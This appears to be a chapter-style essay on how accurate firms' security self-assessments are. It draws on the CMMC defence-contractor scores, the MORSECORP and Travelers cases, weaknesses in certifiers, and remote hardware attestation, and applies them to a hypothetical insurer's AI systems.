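American contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must meet 110 security requirements. They also have to score themselves. A firm starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five points for each requirement it hasn't met, depending on its importance:

score = 110 − the points for every unmet requirement.

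The lowest possible score is −203.

Before the scores, the government mostly took contractors at their word. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2019) started with 26 contractors and found nine whose own networks it could usefully examine. All nine had deficiencies, in areas such as multi-factor authentication, password strength and fixing known weaknesses. The auditors also found that contracting offices had no process for checking a firm's security before awarding a contract. The sample wasn't random, so the results don't show how common such deficiencies were across the industry.

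That year the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a programme meant to move away from "self-attestation", according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). Under the programme's final design, firms with the least sensitive information would still assess themselves. Most firms with sensitive defence information would need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years, and government inspectors would assess the firms with the most critical information.

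Inspections by the Defense Contract Management Agency suggest that this was a reasonable idea. The agency's John Ellis said that only 25% of the companies it had assessed in recent years met the requirements, according to PubKGroup's *DCMA Developing CMMC Early Adopter Program*. The agency gives priority to important programmes and to firms with known threats or incidents, so the figure for contractors in general could be higher or lower.

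The other 75% had not necessarily lied, either. A company that gave itself 60 points and then failed an inspection had told the truth about its shortcomings. Measuring exaggeration would require comparing each firm's own score with the inspector's. The agency presumably has both scores for many firms, and if it published the differences without names, researchers would learn more about self-reports than they could from another survey.

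### The MORSECORP case

One such pair of scores is public. In January 2021, MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The company corrected the official record in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. The Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* gives these dates and scores, which the company admitted as part of a settlement in 2025.

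A score of 104 means that between two and six requirements were unmet. Since no requirement is worth more than five points, a score of −142 means that more than 50 were unmet. Worsening security during the eighteen months between the two scores is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, because MORSECORP admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the required controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. Until January 2021 it also didn't have a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems, the document a firm is supposed to score itself against.

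The case shows how wrong a self-assessment can be, but it can't be treated as typical, because the government sues over the worst ones it hears about. A whistleblower exposed this one and received $851,000 of the $4.6 million.

Many contractors do admit to large gaps. Their contracts require all 110 controls, but in a survey of 302 defence contractors reported by MeriTalk (2026), the average self-reported score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. Only 65% of those that had submitted a score to the government were very or extremely confident that it was accurate, down from 89%. CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance and benefits if contractors doubt their scores.

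### The suspension of outside assessments in 2026

Outside assessments were due to become a common condition of new contracts on 10 November 2026, but on 13 July the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, suspended the plan. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributes the suspension to cost, which it says was forcing innovative companies out of defence work. Self-assessments remain compulsory, and the government will still inspect selected firms itself.

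The Cyber AB, the non-profit body that accredits the outside assessors, objected in its response to the department, calling self-assessment a failed method (The Cyber AB, 2026). It had to meet the same 110 requirements itself, and found that its self-assessment was less rigorous than a practice assessment and the official one that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, because IT staff are assessing their own work and their managers may see every gap as a failure by the staff.

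The Cyber AB has a stake in outside assessment, but its admission is still useful evidence because it knew the requirements unusually well, expected an inspection and had good reason to get its self-assessment right.

Contractors disagreed. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses and that over half supported the suspension. Most of them would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October. For now, the suspension leaves the programme relying mostly on self-assessment, which it was created to replace. The suspension was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge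 Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

### Whether penalties make statements honest

With outside assessments suspended, the main deterrent is the False Claims Act, the law used against MORSECORP. It lets the government recover money from firms that knowingly make false claims for payment, and it lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. The Justice Department has kept using it. In June 2026, LOGZONE, a US Navy contractor, agreed to pay $507,144. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026) interprets the case as a sign of closer scrutiny of self-assessments. In November, ILC Dover and a related company agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government hadn't identified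 any attack or data breach.

A rough calculation shows when such penalties should deter a firm that thinks only about money. If skipping the work saves S dollars, and a firm that gets caught pays F, cheating costs more than it saves when the chance of getting caught is above

S / F.

The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $388,600 even without an outside assessor, according to Troutman (2026). A settlement the size of MORSECORP's would offset that saving only if the firm expected at least an 8% chance of getting caught (388,600 / 4,600,000), and one the size of LOGZONE's only if it expected at least a 77% chance. The calculation leaves out legal fees, lost contracts and the managers' consciences, all of which give firms more reason to be honest. But the chance of an inspection is small. By October 2024, government assessors had examined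 357 organisations, while the department expected over 8,000 medium and large ones to need an outside assessment. Much of any deterrence must therefore come from whistleblowers.

A penalty also can't correct a mistake the firm doesn't know it has made. It can give managers a reason to check more carefully before they sign, which is probably its most useful effect.

### Travelers and the insurance application

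Insurers can impose a different penalty by cancelling the policy. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to the insurer Travelers for cyber insurance in 2022 and said on the form that it required multi-factor authentication. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) reports that the chief executive and the person responsible for network security signed the form. Travelers issued the policy in April. In May, attackers got into the manufacturer's servers and installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

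After investigating, Travelers alleged that the company had used multi-factor authentication to protect only its firewall, not its servers, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson.

Travelers didn't need to prove a deliberate lie. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* explains that an insurer in Illinois can void a policy if a false answer materially affected its decision to accept the risk. In August 2022, both sides asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, so the company had no cover for the May attack or anything else (Insurance Journal, 2022, quotes their agreement). The case never went to trial, so the claim that the answer was false remains an untested allegation.

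British law is somewhat more lenient. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that applicants owe insurers a "duty of fair presentation" under the Insurance Act 2015. If an applicant breaks that duty carelessly rather than deliberately, and the insurer would still have covered it for a higher premium, the insurer can usually reduce the payout but not refuse it.

An AI question on an application form could easily lead to the same dispute. Suppose an insurer asks Wexcombe whether it "filters inputs to its AI systems". Wexcombe filters messages to the chatbot but not photographs sent to the damage estimator, so a yes would be true only of the chatbot. The insurer would have little reason to check this until Wexcombe made a large claim. Wexcombe would be much safer if it attached a list of its systems and marked which ones have a filter.

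The lessons from defence contractors only partly apply to AI. The 110 requirements cover general cyber security, so the scores don't measure how often firms misreport defences against poisoning. But the reasons for the errors seem likely to apply to AI too. Staff grade their own work, the firm wants the business, and people count a control on one system as covering all of them. Honest mistakes are probably more common with AI, because the questions are vaguer than the defence requirements, which come with 320 detailed assessment objectives.

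But a manager who answers a telephone survey has no contract to win, which removes a motive for exaggerating as well as the penalty for it. The gap in DSIT's survey figures could therefore be smaller than the one at MORSECORP.

### What auditors miss

One problem with audits and certificates is that the firm being assessed usually chooses and pays its assessor, and an assessor known for failing firms will lose customers. Some of the experts interviewed for the evaluation of Cyber Essentials also questioned whether the same company should advise a client and then assess it. An assessor who has told Wexcombe how to restrict its database account is unlikely to find fault with that advice a month later. But many small firms have nobody else to ask, and 53% of the certificate holders who needed help turned to their assessor.

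Rahaman, Wang and Yao tested certifiers in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (2019). Businesses that take card payments online often have to pay an approved company to scan their websites for weaknesses. The researchers built a shopping website with 35 known weaknesses that they could switch on and off, and had six scanning services examine it. None of the six fully followed the card industry's guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for a site that still had serious weaknesses. They also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with their own scanner and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have made the site fail.

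This is better evidence than most complaints about auditors, because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Somebody could test AI assessors the same way by building a chatbot with ten known flaws, applying for every certificate on the market and publishing which flaws each assessor found.

Human auditors can be careless too. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) re-examined 16 outside audits of defence contractors' costs. Eleven broke professional standards, and in eight the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence to support their conclusions. The inspectors had picked audits that covered large sums and in which the auditors had questioned little of the cost, so the usual failure rate is probably lower. These audits also covered accounts rather than security, but accountants have had generations to agree on what counts as enough evidence, far longer than the few years AI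 auditors have had.

A narrow scope can hide problems even from a careful auditor. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, four of them badly protected, and the auditor tests five at random. The chance that all five are fine is

(36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 57%.

If the company picks the five, the chance is even higher. A buyer should therefore check which systems the certificate covers and ask who chose the sample.

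Certificates also go out of date. On a random day, a one-year certificate is six months old on average, and a three-year certificate is 18 months old. By then, the chatbot may be running on a different model. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule for releases in the same week that attackers exploited it, and an annual audit would almost certainly have missed the change. SC Media reports that Kirsten Davies, the Department of War's chief information officer, also wants the defence programme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time.

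### Attestation by hardware

A computer can produce fresh evidence for one kind of claim whenever a customer asks. Suppose Wexcombe's chatbot vendor promises that it runs a particular model, with software that never stores conversations. Wexcombe can't inspect the data centre every day, but some processors can produce a signed statement about the software they are running. This is called remote attestation, and it works roughly as follows.

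1. The chip maker builds a secret key into the processor and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key.
2. When the vendor starts its service in a protected area of the machine's memory, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. That software then computes a hash of the model file and adds it to the record.
3. Wexcombe's program sends the server a random number. The processor signs the hashes together with that number, so the vendor can't reuse an old answer.
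4. Wexcombe's program checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with published values. If everything matches, it sends the customer's question, encrypted so that only the protected area can read it.

Apple uses this approach for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple records the hashes of its server software in a public log, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software is in the log. Outside researchers can download the software and look for problems.

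Successful attestation is strong evidence that a specific version is installed on the server that answered. If the customer's program connects only to servers that pass attestation, this evidence covers every server that receives the customer's data. Few audits can show either of these things on the day the customer needs to know.

Attestation, like a publisher's signature, doesn't show that the software or the model is good. The published value is only as trustworthy as the people who examined the version it identifies. If the vendor publishes a hash but keeps the code secret, Wexcombe can tell that the software hasn't changed but not what it does. The permissions Wexcombe gave the chatbot in its own database are also outside the protected area.

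The hardware can also be attacked. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers connected equipment costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from protected areas on Intel and AMD machines, which let them forge attestations. The attack required physical access to the machine. Most hackers don't have that, but the company that owns the server does, and its promise is the one the customer wants to check. Attestation works best when the vendor rents machines from a large cloud company that has no reason to help it cheat.

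### What checking costs a small firm

Certified firms in the 2023 evaluation of Cyber Essentials spent an average of £4,941, excluding a few extreme cases and including consultants and new equipment as well as the certificate. Wexcombe could easily afford that, but a firm with four employees might not be able to.

The American programme costs far more. The Small Business Administration estimates that it costs a small firm $388,600 without an outside assessor and $593,800 with one, so about two thirds of the cost remains even without an outside assessment. Lyndon Lattie, who runs the five-person company SmartCert, told Congress that it had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs, or nearly $40,000 per employee. The Cyber AB responds that about 80% of the assessor companies are themselves small businesses and have largely met the same requirements. But those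 companies specialise in security, so they don't have to hire outside help as a machine shop does.

Dropping the checks also has a drawback for honest firms. Kelly Fletcher, then a deputy chief information officer at the Department of Defense, pointed out that a contractor that pays for security has to compete with one that only claims to have it. PubKGroup's summary calls this a potentially unlevel playing field.

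Checking fewer things would cost less. The contractors at the November hearing complained that unclear labels on government documents force them to secure whole networks when only a few files are sensitive. Wexcombe could avoid the same problem by deciding which of its AI systems could do the most damage. A specialist could spend several days attacking the chatbot's access to customer records and the fraud model's connection to the payment system, and leave the damage estimator for another year. The chatbot vendor could pay for one thorough assessment of its service and share the report with all its customers, although each customer would still have to check its own permissions. For everything else, Wexcombe could write "not tested" on the form, as long as its customers and insurer don't treat that answer as worse than an unsupported yes.
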